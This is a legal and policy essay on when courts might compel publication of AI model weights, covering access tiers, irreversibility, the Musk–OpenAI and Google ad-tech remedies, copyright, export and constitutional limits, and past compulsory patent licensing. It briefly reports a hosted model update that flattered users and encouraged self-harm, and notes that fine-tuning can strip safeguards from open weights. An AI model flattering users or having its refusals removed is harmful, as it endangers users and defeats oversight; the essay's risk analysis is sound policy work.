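# When ordering an AI model's public release creates more risk than it removes

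## What it means to order a model released

A compelled release happens when a court, a regulator or a law requires a company to publish the weights of an AI model it built, against its will. The question usually comes up when a judge is choosing a remedy, which is what a court orders to undo or prevent a legal wrong. The judge may have found that the company broke a promise it made to raise charitable money, shut out its rivals, or used someone else's property. The winning side then asks the judge to make the company publish the model so that everyone can have access to it.

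Publication ends the company's exclusivity, which it may have gained through its wrongdoing, and gives the public something useful, so the request is not absurd. But publication also makes the model permanently available to anyone for any purpose, and a finding of wrongdoing does not show how dangerous that is.

### Model weights

A model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs come out right. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, explain to lawyers that these billions of numbers store what the model learned in compressed form. They liken the surrounding program code to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture. The furniture comparison understates the value of the weights. They are the product of training, which for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues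 (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*.

The weights are also a file that people can copy. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking the developer, and can alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Running a large model takes serious equipment. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, needs at least 217 GB (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is too much for ordinary home computers, but anyone able to rent a bigger machine can still run it.

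### The steps between closed and open

A developer can open or withhold each component of a model separately: the weights, the code, the training data, the hidden instructions that steer a deployed chatbot, and the usage logs. For this reason, Nobel and colleagues call the common premise that a model is either open or closed flawed. A court order to "release the model" or "make it open source" leaves unclear which of these components the company must hand over, and to whom.

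The steps below follow Bengio and colleagues' scale and add two that matter for remedies, access for outside testers and a licence to named firms.

| Step | What the recipient gets | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted service | Answers through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Filter, log, suspend accounts, change or withdraw the model | Midjourney v7, Claude 4, GPT-5 |
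| Access for outside testers | Closer inspection under agreed conditions | Limit what testers see and keep, end the access | The UK government's AI institute examining OpenAI models |
| Licence to named firms | Use of the model, or a copy of the weights, under contract | Choose the recipients, enforce the contract, cut off a hosted service | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected defenders |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and alter anywhere | Publish advice and newer versions, sue over licence terms | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
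| Weights with code and data | The same, plus the means to study how the model came about | The same | BLOOM |

A licence to named firms can cover two different arrangements. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Anthropic gave trusted security teams the use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, and kept it off general sale. A firm with this kind of access can lose it at any time. A compulsory licence, which is permission to use protected technology that the owner must grant, might instead put the model file on the licensee's computers. Whether the model stays with the licensed firms would then depend on how well they guard the file, because a thief or a careless employee could release it to the world.

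A licence can restrict how people use published weights, but it only deters those who fear being sued. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, makes any company with more than 700 million monthly users negotiate separate terms, and an attached policy lists forbidden uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition, and concludes that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the licence permits. That seems right for the misuse a judge would worry about most.

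The most important distinction is whether people can download the model's weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the same distinction. Before the weights are released, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor for abuse or shut the model down, but it can do none of these things to copies that people have already downloaded.

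### What changes on publication

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published the same year. Users were downloading that model more than three million times a month when the paper was written, and OpenAI could not have replaced their copies with an earlier version. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

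An appeal court can reverse a judgment and a company can get its money back. Nobody can reverse this.

Release also limits the developer's ability to monitor how the model is used. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are and look for patterns of abuse in their requests. Once people run the model on their own machines, the developer cannot see those requests and often cannot trace a particular harm back to the model. A court that keeps jurisdiction to "review the effects" of its order may therefore have very little evidence of them.

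A model's safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harm. Some are separate programs that run alongside the model, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others come from training, and fine-tuning can undo them. Even ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals without the user noticing. People can also misuse a model without knowing how to remove its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove them and republish the model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

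Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open-weights model by what a well-resourced recipient could make it do after modifying it, not by how it behaves on the day of release. A court deciding whether to order a release should therefore apply the same test rather than rely on a company's demonstration of a well-behaved assistant.

The same loss of control produces the benefits of release. Researchers can examine the inside of a model only if they have its weights. Hospitals and governments can run the model without sending their data to anyone, and small firms and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to their needs. Bengio and colleagues accept that these gains may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. Most models published so far probably belong in that class, and the concern is with the few that don't.

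### Why compulsion is different

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a useful comparison because the company chose its own timetable. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai decided to hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and let only selected security partners use the sensitive abilities. It published the weights on 28 August on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

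The two sides that disagree about whether this release was careful both have a stake in the answer. Tse and colleagues present it as a working example of staged access, in a framework that Z.ai co-wrote. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, call the safeguards lax and think the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they grant that it also helps defenders. Two weeks looks short, but Z.ai set its own schedule. If the tests had gone badly, it could have taken another month or published nothing without being in contempt of court.

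When a court orders a model released, the release date depends on how long pleadings, trial and appeal take, not on whether anyone has finished testing it. By the time of judgment, the model named in the complaint may be so old that publishing it hurts nobody. But the order may also cover the company's current models, including one that nobody had in mind when the case began.

The developer also loses the option to wait, which matters more here than in most disputes because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model at any later time but can never close an open one. Delay can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, they were describing GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, as having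 similarly strong abilities. Those months were defence lead time, the time defenders need to blunt a new capability. Delay also has drawbacks, since a claimant who has won is entitled to a remedy and a company that lost can always think of one more test. Still, a judge who sets an unconditional publication date gives up the court's option to wait as well as the developer's.

An ordered release can also differ from a planned one in how the model was built. One of the more durable protections for open weights is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since a recipient can't restore an ability the model never learned. Even this is incomplete, because a user can supply the missing information later. A company that plans to publish its model can filter the data in advance, but one that plans to keep the model on its own servers has less reason to, because it can rely on filters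 and account checks on its service. An order to publish removes those safeguards and leaves whatever the model learned in training. One model may therefore be much less suitable for release than another with the same test score.

Whoever decides whether to order a release may have no technical staff. A specialist regulator might have some, but a trial judge generally has only the parties' experts and the evidence relevant to the alleged wrong. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026, the judge made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a sensible way to try liability, but it means a court can reach the remedy stage with extensive evidence about who promised what and almost none about what the model can do. The developer knows the most about the model's capabilities, but it has a strong commercial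 reason to describe the model as too dangerous to share.

Voluntary releases often lack documented precautions too. Casper and colleagues reviewed the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a reported test of what the model could do after deliberate tampering, and none of the ten mentioned a staged release. A court that required such tests would be asking for more than most of the industry has done voluntarily.

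### Four terms

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful uplift to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. Releasing a model as good at cyberattacks as GLM-5.3 would have added a great deal of risk in April 2026, but would add much less now that anyone can download GLM-5.3. A known weakness of this measure is that a judge sees only one release, while a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

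A *capability level* is a range of ability defined by what a model lets a given kind of user do. Helping a beginner repeat a known attack belongs to one level, and helping a state weapons programme belongs to a higher one. Companies already use such levels to decide when stricter safeguards apply. Tse and colleagues want those safeguards to apply at a lower level for published weights than for a hosted service, because there are no later controls once weights are published.

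A *proliferation hazard* is a release where the risk of spreading dangerous abilities outweighs the public benefit. Publishing the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would very likely have been one, because defenders had not yet begun to look for the flaws it could exploit.

The evidence on all four is lopsided. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If so, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A judge who refuses publication only when danger is proven will order the release of some dangerous models, but requiring proof of safety may mean that no capable model is ever released.

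### The questions, in order

1. What was the wrong, and does the law allow publication as a cure for it? If money or a change of control would put things right, the inquiry can stop here.
2. What would the public gain from this particular model, and which components would it need in order to gain it?
3. What could a capable recipient do with the weights after altering them? The answer has to come from tests on the model itself, preferably by someone neither party pays.
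4. How much of that can people already do with models and other sources open to them, and how soon would a comparable open model appear anyway?
5. At the capability level the tests find, does the expected harm exceed the gain, allowing for how ready the defenders are?
6. Would a narrower order, such as supervised access or a licence to named firms, deliver most of the gain?
7. If publication is still the answer, on what date, after which tests, and who has the power to stop it the day before?

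## Who has asked for forced release, and what the law allows

Two litigants have asked American judges for something close to a compelled release, and neither got it. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, asked a court to hold the company to a promise of openness. The US Justice Department asked for Google to be made to publish part of the software behind its advertising monopoly. Authors and programmers whose work was used as training data could instead sue under copyright law, though the legal theories that would require publication are largely untested.

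### What Musk asked for in 2024

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wrote in its certificate of incorporation that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", a promise with several qualifications. Musk says he gave the non-profit more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued it in a San Francisco court in February 2024.

Musk's *Complaint* (2024) relies on what he calls the Founding Agreement, which he pieced together from the certificate and from emails with his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. By his account, the three men agreed that OpenAI would be a non-profit and that its technology would be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". Those terms would have allowed the company to withhold technology because it was dangerous, but not because it was commercially valuable.

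Musk cited GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as evidence of what the promise meant in practice. He pointed out that OpenAI published the full version even though its own researchers had found that people thought the model's text convincing, that someone could fine-tune it for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. He left out that OpenAI published a small version first and then larger ones over about nine months, while it looked for signs of misuse. That history is more consistent with weighing the risk before publishing than with a duty to publish regardless of what the researchers find.

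Musk's evidence of the breach was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 as a paid service while keeping its design secret. He alleged that the secrecy was for commercial reasons, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, stood to make a fortune from selling the model. He alleged this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a claimant believes but can't yet prove.

Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to continue its "long-standing practice" of making its research and technology available to the public. He also asked for money, an account of how OpenAI had spent his donations, and a declaration that GPT-4 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI had excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so that declaration would have cut Microsoft off from the model.

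It is hard to tell what the order would have made OpenAI publish. In 2018 and 2019 the company published trained models. In 2020 it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft and published only a paper, but Musk counted that as openness too, since the paper helped others build similar models. The "practice" could therefore mean publishing weights or only a good description. When Musk listed what he said OpenAI had wrongly withheld about GPT-4, he named its architecture, hardware, training method and amount of computation, but not its weights. He also objected to the paywall. A judge who granted the order in Musk's words would have left the most dangerous question, whether OpenAI had to publish the weights, to a later dispute over compliance.

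The order is also in tension with the declaration. Musk wrote in the same complaint that AGI is perhaps the greatest existential threat humanity faces. He then argued that GPT-4 was AGI and that OpenAI must therefore make such technology available for everyone's benefit. On this theory, the more capable the court found a model to be, the stronger the claim to publication would be, even though publication would be a worse idea. Publishing GPT-4 would do little harm now, given what anyone can already download, but the order Musk wanted had no end date and would have applied to its successors.

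OpenAI called the suit frivolous and said Musk was a competitor who wanted to use its work to help his new company, xAI, catch up (Fortune, 2024). The argument about competition has some merit, whoever is right about the promise. Publishing a model gives it to the claimant's company along with everyone else, and a rival with its own data centres is better placed than almost anyone to exploit it.

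Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before a judge ruled on whether it could go ahead, and sued again in federal court that August.

### Safety and openness in one injunction

Musk brought 26 claims in the federal case, and four of them against OpenAI survived to trial. The one that matters most for publication was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI took gifts for one purpose and used them for another. According to OpenAI (2026), Musk told the court in January 2026 that the only remedy he wanted was a payment to himself of more than $100 billion. On 7 April, about three weeks before the trial, he gave up any money for himself and asked for a set of injunctions instead (Musk, 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*).

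Most of the remedies Elon Musk sought against OpenAI were about control and money. He wanted the judge to remove Sam Altman from the non-profit's board, remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their executive posts, make both men and Microsoft hand their gains to the non-profit, and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. But the first remedy on his list was a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its original commitments. He named "safety-first AI development" and "open research" among them, and said that the gains should go to the public rather than a few investors. The court would keep its authority over any future product release that touched on those commitments, and could punish a breach as contempt.

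Musk relied on section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which lets certain people sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. That wording looks broad enough to cover an order to publish, if publishing was the purpose of the gift. Breach of charitable trust is probably the best legal ground for a forced release, because the order would only require the charity to do what it accepted the money for.

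The two duties could conflict. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that can break into hospital networks, and its researchers want to keep the weights private. On a broad reading, the duty of open research would require OpenAI to publish them, and the duty of safety-first development would forbid it. OpenAI would risk contempt either way, so it would have to ask the judge, who would then be deciding when to publish leading AI models for as long as the injunction lasted. In Musk's own account of the 2015 agreement, safety took priority over openness. In the 2026 notice, he listed both duties with no rule for when they conflict.

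The vagueness would probably have helped OpenAI. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to describe in reasonable detail what an injunction makes someone do, and in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) the Supreme Court held that civil contempt is not appropriate when there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred the conduct. A company could cite that doubt whether it kept a dangerous model private or kept a harmless one private in order to sell it. To avoid both results, the judge would have to define "open research" as papers, code or weights, state which duty prevails, and name who would assess the danger.

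OpenAI objected within three days. It argued that Musk had never pleaded these remedies and had disowned some of them when asked, and it noted that the court had already held that he could not sue on the charity's behalf. OpenAI also argued that an open-ended injunction would require the judge to "evaluate and police future business decisions as they arise" and would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity and had spent more than a year reviewing the restructuring before approving it.

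The pleading argument is weaker than it looks, because Rule 54 lets a federal court grant relief the winner never requested in the complaint, as long as the other side had a fair chance to respond. The argument about the attorneys general is much stronger. Public officials supervise charities partly because donors may have interests of their own, and this donor owned a competitor.

In its ten pages of argument, OpenAI never suggested that publishing a model could hurt anybody. It had easier arguments and did not need that one. But neither party raised the risk to the public, so a judge who relied on them to do so would not have heard about it.

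The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*). Musk said he would appeal.

The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had made or broken an enforceable promise to publish its technology. Nor did the court decide what "open research" covers or whether a donor can get an injunction like this. Someone who sues in time could raise all of these questions again. A state attorney general would be the natural claimant and would not share Musk's difficulty over standing, but the two who supervise OpenAI have already approved its present structure and would find it awkward to attack.

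### Google's auction rules

The Justice Department's request to Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia was narrower and better defined. In April 2025 she had found that Google illegally monopolised two markets in the software that sells advertising space on websites. When someone opens a news page, a program called an ad server picks the advertisement to show. Google owns the dominant ad server, DFP, and AdX, an exchange that supplies many of the bids for the space. DFP picks the winning bid using rules called its "final auction logic", which publishers cannot see. Industry witnesses testified that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect.

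The Justice Department proposed that Google sell AdX, separate the final auction logic and license it as open source, and sell the rest of DFP later if competition had not recovered. In its September brief, before the trial, it had called AdX and the auction logic the two "chief weapons" of Google's campaign (Justice Department, 2025). In the *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025), the department argued that publication would expose the rules deciding which ads appear on more than 90% of websites. Publishers could then choose an ad server knowing how it would treat them, and new competitors would find it easier to enter. The department quoted testimony from an industry witness, Grant Whitmore, who called the idea "a great start".

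Google offered instead to share data that would let publishers see how the final auction logic had treated them, without what it called the "damage and unworkability" of an open-source auction. Some who wanted Google to lose also doubted the government's tactics. Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, who followed the trial closely, told AdExchanger that the department had made the remedies phase harder for itself by raising the idea of a final auction logic at all.

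On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals in a two-page order that PPC Land (2026) said at the time gave no explanation. The court unsealed her reasons later that month, and *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) summarises them. Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex and too much work for Google, and that orders to share data and work with rivals' systems would do the same job. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for unlawful tying, which means making customers take one product to get another. Her other reasons were that the government had no committed buyer for AdX and that AI might unsettle the market on its own. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed".

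Much of this reasoning concerns the sale of a business and doesn't apply to publishing software, which needs no buyer. But the point about lesser orders does apply. If publishers object that they can't see how an auction treats them, giving them auction data would address much of that complaint without publishing the code. In the Google search case, another federal judge had similarly ordered Google to give rivals some of its search data. A claimant who wants a model's weights should expect to be told that access through a hosted service is enough.

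According to Montoya, Brinkema also held that courts do not impose structural remedies to make certain that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. That removes one of the main reasons to order publication, which is that the company can't undo it once everyone has the file. An order to treat rivals fairly works only while the company obeys it. Montoya thinks the judge gave too little weight to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one abusive policy with another, and she may turn out to be right. The restrictions will last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted.

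The lesser orders have been slow to draft. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the two sides were still disputing the text of the final judgment a month after the ruling. The government wanted the exchange open to rivals within six months, while Google wanted twelve, with up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. They also disagreed about the monitor's powers. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360.

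An antitrust court might order publication in some cases. The Justice Department's lawyers took the aims of a remedy from *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that a decree should free the market from the illegal conduct, end the monopoly, deny the company the fruits of its violation and prevent a repeat. An order to publish a model would serve the third of these aims well if the company got the model by breaking the law, but it may do little to end the monopoly. A company that dominates through exclusive deals with phone makers, or because it owns most of the computing power, would still have that advantage after its rivals had downloaded the weights.

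Auction rules are also much easier to publish than a model, because people can read them and they are no use for building a weapon. Brinkema still refused to order their release, and the reasons Montoya reports do not include danger to the public.

### Could a software licence force a model open?

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms and supply the source code. The best-known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Models that write software were trained on large amounts of code, some of it under copyleft licences. Under the copyleft theory, a model trained on such code is a modified version of it, so the developer must share the model on the same terms.

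A claimant would first have to show that the developer needed the licence. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and if training is fair use, the licence conditions do not apply. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers on this point, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both cases were about books, and the judge in *Kadrey* stressed that authors with better evidence of harm to their market might win.

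The model must then count as a copy or adaptation of the code. European judges disagreed on a similar question within a week of each other in November 2025. In a case brought against OpenAI by the music-rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that a model's weights contained copies of the song lyrics it could reproduce. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that stores no copies of the pictures it learned from is not an infringing copy. A programmer would have the strongest case with evidence that the model reproduces long stretches of his code.

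Even then the licence may not apply, because most copyleft duties begin only when someone distributes the program, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers does not distribute it. The Affero GPL is stricter and also covers modified programs that people use over a network, but far less code is released under it. So the theory works best against a developer that has already given its weights to licensees or published them on restrictive terms, and badly against one that has kept them secret.

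The last difficulty is that the usual copyright remedy stops copying but doesn't compel publication. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a federal appeals court held that open-source terms can be conditions enforceable through copyright, so the owner can ask a judge to stop further copying, and the infringer can comply by stopping. To get publication, the claimant has to treat the licence as a contract and ask for specific performance, an order to do what one promised. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, tried this in 2021 against the television maker Vizio, demanding source code for software in its televisions. In 2022 a federal judge accepted that the claim was one of contract and returned it to a California state court, where a judge refused to dismiss it in December 2023. This is encouraging for television owners who want the source code, but a claim to a language model's weights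 would go well beyond it.

The theory may also rule out the release it is meant to secure. Training data contains code under incompatible licences. For example, nobody can lawfully distribute a combination of code licensed only under version 2 of the GPL and code under version 3. If a model is an adaptation of everything it was trained on, no licence would allow the developer to publish it, and the owners of the other code could sue to stop the release that the first owner had won.

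### Public domain as a penalty

The public-domain theory is simpler. It holds that a company that trained its model on works it had no right to use should release the model to the public whose writing went into it. The argument has some moral force. A rich company may treat money damages as just a business cost, and deleting the model, which a court might order instead, destroys something useful.

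"Public domain" means only that nobody owns the copyright. A model's weights may already have no copyright protection in the United States, because American law requires a human author and an automatic process sets the numbers. Companies protect their weights with secrecy, security and contracts. Declaring a model to be in the public domain would leave those protections in place, so a claimant would need a further order requiring the company to hand over the weights.

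The nearest thing to a legal basis for forced release is section 503 of the US Copyright Act, under which a court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that someone could use to make more. The claimant would have to persuade a judge that publication is a reasonable disposition. Section 503 hardly applies unless the model contains copies of the claimant's books, and if it does, publishing the model would make those copies permanently available to everyone in the world and lead to much more of the copying the claimant sued over. The same infringement can't justify both publishing a model and destroying it, and a judge choosing between the two would find destruction much closer to the statute's wording.

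Other authors would also have an interest in the outcome, since a training set holds the work of a very large number of people, most of whom will not be parties to the case. The authors in *Bartz* settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion and Anthropic's promise to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. The settlement did not affect the models. Someone who wants publication to be the standard penalty for unlawful training should probably ask a legislature for it, since the existing statute gives a judge little basis for ordering it.

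### Export controls

Publishing a file on the internet sends it abroad, and a judge can't order a company to break export law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice. Anthropic could comply because it ran the models on its own service. If a court had made it publish the weights in May, it couldn't have withdrawn the copies others had already downloaded.

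A claimant could argue that publication takes the weights outside the export rules. American export regulations generally do not cover software and technology that are already public, and the department's first rule on model weights, which it issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May, exempted published models. This argument would be risky to rely on, because the exemption is itself a regulation that the government can narrow. It did so in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer or a milling machine make gun parts, which stay under control even when someone posts them online. Weights are similar to those files because anyone with the right machine can use them.

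Limiting the release to Americans would not help much either. The developer would have to check who was downloading, even inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there also counts as an export. The order would then be for managed access, in which only vetted people get the material, and only under conditions. Other countries have similar powers, and the Dutch government once used its own to require a licence for a paper on H5N1 bird flu.

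A careful judge would make a publication order subject to any required export licence and ask the Commerce Department for its view before setting a date. A state court has particular reason to do so because it cannot override a federal licensing decision.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a developer could argue that an order to publish a model violates that right. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed a restriction aimed at what the code does when someone runs it.

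Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because people don't write them and can't read them for their ideas. In the closest dispute, in 2016, Apple argued that an order to write software for unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone would compel it to speak. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the government dropped the case before the court ruled on that argument.

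The argument is weaker still when a court orders publication to remedy a broken promise to publish, because the company itself chose to make that speech. It would be stronger against a law that required every developer to describe its models or data. xAI made that kind of argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Four months later, Musk asked a court to impose open research on OpenAI.

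Developers who argue that weights are speech could also help people who want to release dangerous models. If weights are speech, the government needs a good reason to stop anyone from publishing them, and those people would cite the same cases.

### Trade secrets and takings

xAI also argued that California was taking its trade secrets without paying for them, and this objection is more serious. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after promising to keep it confidential. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. A legislature that forced companies to publish valuable weights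 would face the same claim, and the bill for a leading model could be enormous.

A court that has found wrongdoing is in a different position, because judges routinely take property from wrongdoers without compensating them for the proceeds they give up. Whether a judge's ruling can ever be a taking is unsettled, since only four justices said it could in *Stop the Beach Renourishment v. Florida* (2010). The developer would have a better argument that forced release is disproportionate, because if a tenth of the model's value came from the wrongdoing, an order to publish would destroy the other nine tenths as well.

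Some of the secrets may belong to other people. Musk's 2024 complaint quoted Microsoft's chief executive as saying "We have all the IP rights and all the capability". A judge who ordered OpenAI to publish would have given away something Microsoft had paid for, and would have had to hear from Microsoft first. Microsoft was a defendant in the later case, but a small supplier of licensed data usually won't be a defendant.

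Trade secrecy could also delay a release. A developer ordered to release a model would immediately ask the court to suspend the order during an appeal, and would have a good chance of succeeding. Courts consider irreparable harm when deciding such requests, and losing a trade secret is a standard example of harm that money cannot repair. Refusing the request would in effect make the appeal pointless, since the model would already be public.

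### Fitting the remedy to the wrong

In *Microsoft*, the appeals court threw out an order to break up the company, partly because the trial judge had not explained how the breakup was "tailored to fit the wrong creating the occasion for the remedy". Every request for a forced release must meet some version of this requirement, and some grounds meet it much better than others.

Forced release fits best as a remedy when a charity took donations to publish its models and then sold them instead, because publication is what the donors paid for. Even then, it fits only as far as the charity's promise. If the charity promised openness subject to safety, a court that orders a dangerous release is enforcing a promise the charity never made. In an antitrust case, the fit depends on whether the company used its exclusive control of the model to shut out rivals. Forced release fits copyright cases worst,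 because the author's injury is that someone copied a book without paying, which payment remedies.

Private claimants also face a limit on how much relief a court can give them. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute about orders blocking a presidential policy, the Supreme Court held that federal courts likely lack the power to give relief broader than the plaintiffs in the case need. A publisher or competitor that asks for a model's public release is asking for much more than that, because a licence in its own name would usually be enough to remedy its injury. A government suing on the public's behalf can answer this objection more easily.

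Courts can also consider evidence of danger when they apply the fit test. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose approach courts have since applied to copyright, the Supreme Court held that a claimant who wants a permanent injunction must show that money can't repair its injury, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A judge can raise the public interest without waiting for the parties to do so. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the court appoint its own expert, who could tell it what the model can do before anyone argues about the date of publication.

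## What the public gains when a technology is forced open

Governments have several times forced companies to share technology, and economists have since measured the effects. In three of the four best-known cases, other people invented more once they could use the technology, though sometimes in a different industry or country from the one the government was trying to help. In the fourth, competitors eventually used the technology, but nobody has shown that the market changed.

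### Two patent monopolies

In the 1940s AT&T ran most of America's telephones. It also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, and Bell Labs, which invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric. In January 1956 the government instead accepted a consent decree, a settlement made binding by a court. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree freed 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those then in force in the United States.

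*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Inventors have to cite the patents they build on even when they no longer have to pay for them. The study matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups continued to be cited at similar rates until 1954. Between 1955, when the settlement was already in sight, and 1960, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, compared with the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. This 17% increase amounts to roughly 1,000 extra citations across all the patents. Companies left out of the decree cited Bell no more than before, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the increase.

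About 70% of the increase in patents came from individual inventors and small young firms. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, thought the lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to start. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion, but that assumes nobody would have made any of these inventions without the free licence.

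There was no increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, although 42% of the patents belonged there. AT&T's local companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so a rival with free patents had almost nobody to sell to. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also finds a lasting gain, but only outside the telecommunications industry. AT&T had proposed the licensing itself, after the Attorney General invited it to suggest concessions "with no real injury". Its shares beat the market by around 11% as the talks progressed in early 1954. A remedy that the defendant proposes and that raises its share price has probably left the monopoly intact.

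Xerox's monopoly depended much more on patents. By 1972 it had about 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers and more than 2,000 patents, which it refused to license to any other maker of such copiers. When IBM brought out a copier, Xerox sued at once. In 1975 Xerox settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to license all its copier patents, American and foreign, to anyone who asked. Each firm got its first three licences free, after which Xerox could charge it at most 1.5% of its revenues.

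*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak 2023) compared technical fields in which Xerox held many patents with related fields in which it held few. After 1975, other firms filed around 160 more American patent applications a year than they otherwise would have, a rise of 1.4%. The smaller percentage doesn't show that the Xerox decree worked less well than Bell's, because the 1.4% is relative to all patenting in the relevant fields, while Bell's 17% is relative to citations to particular patents.

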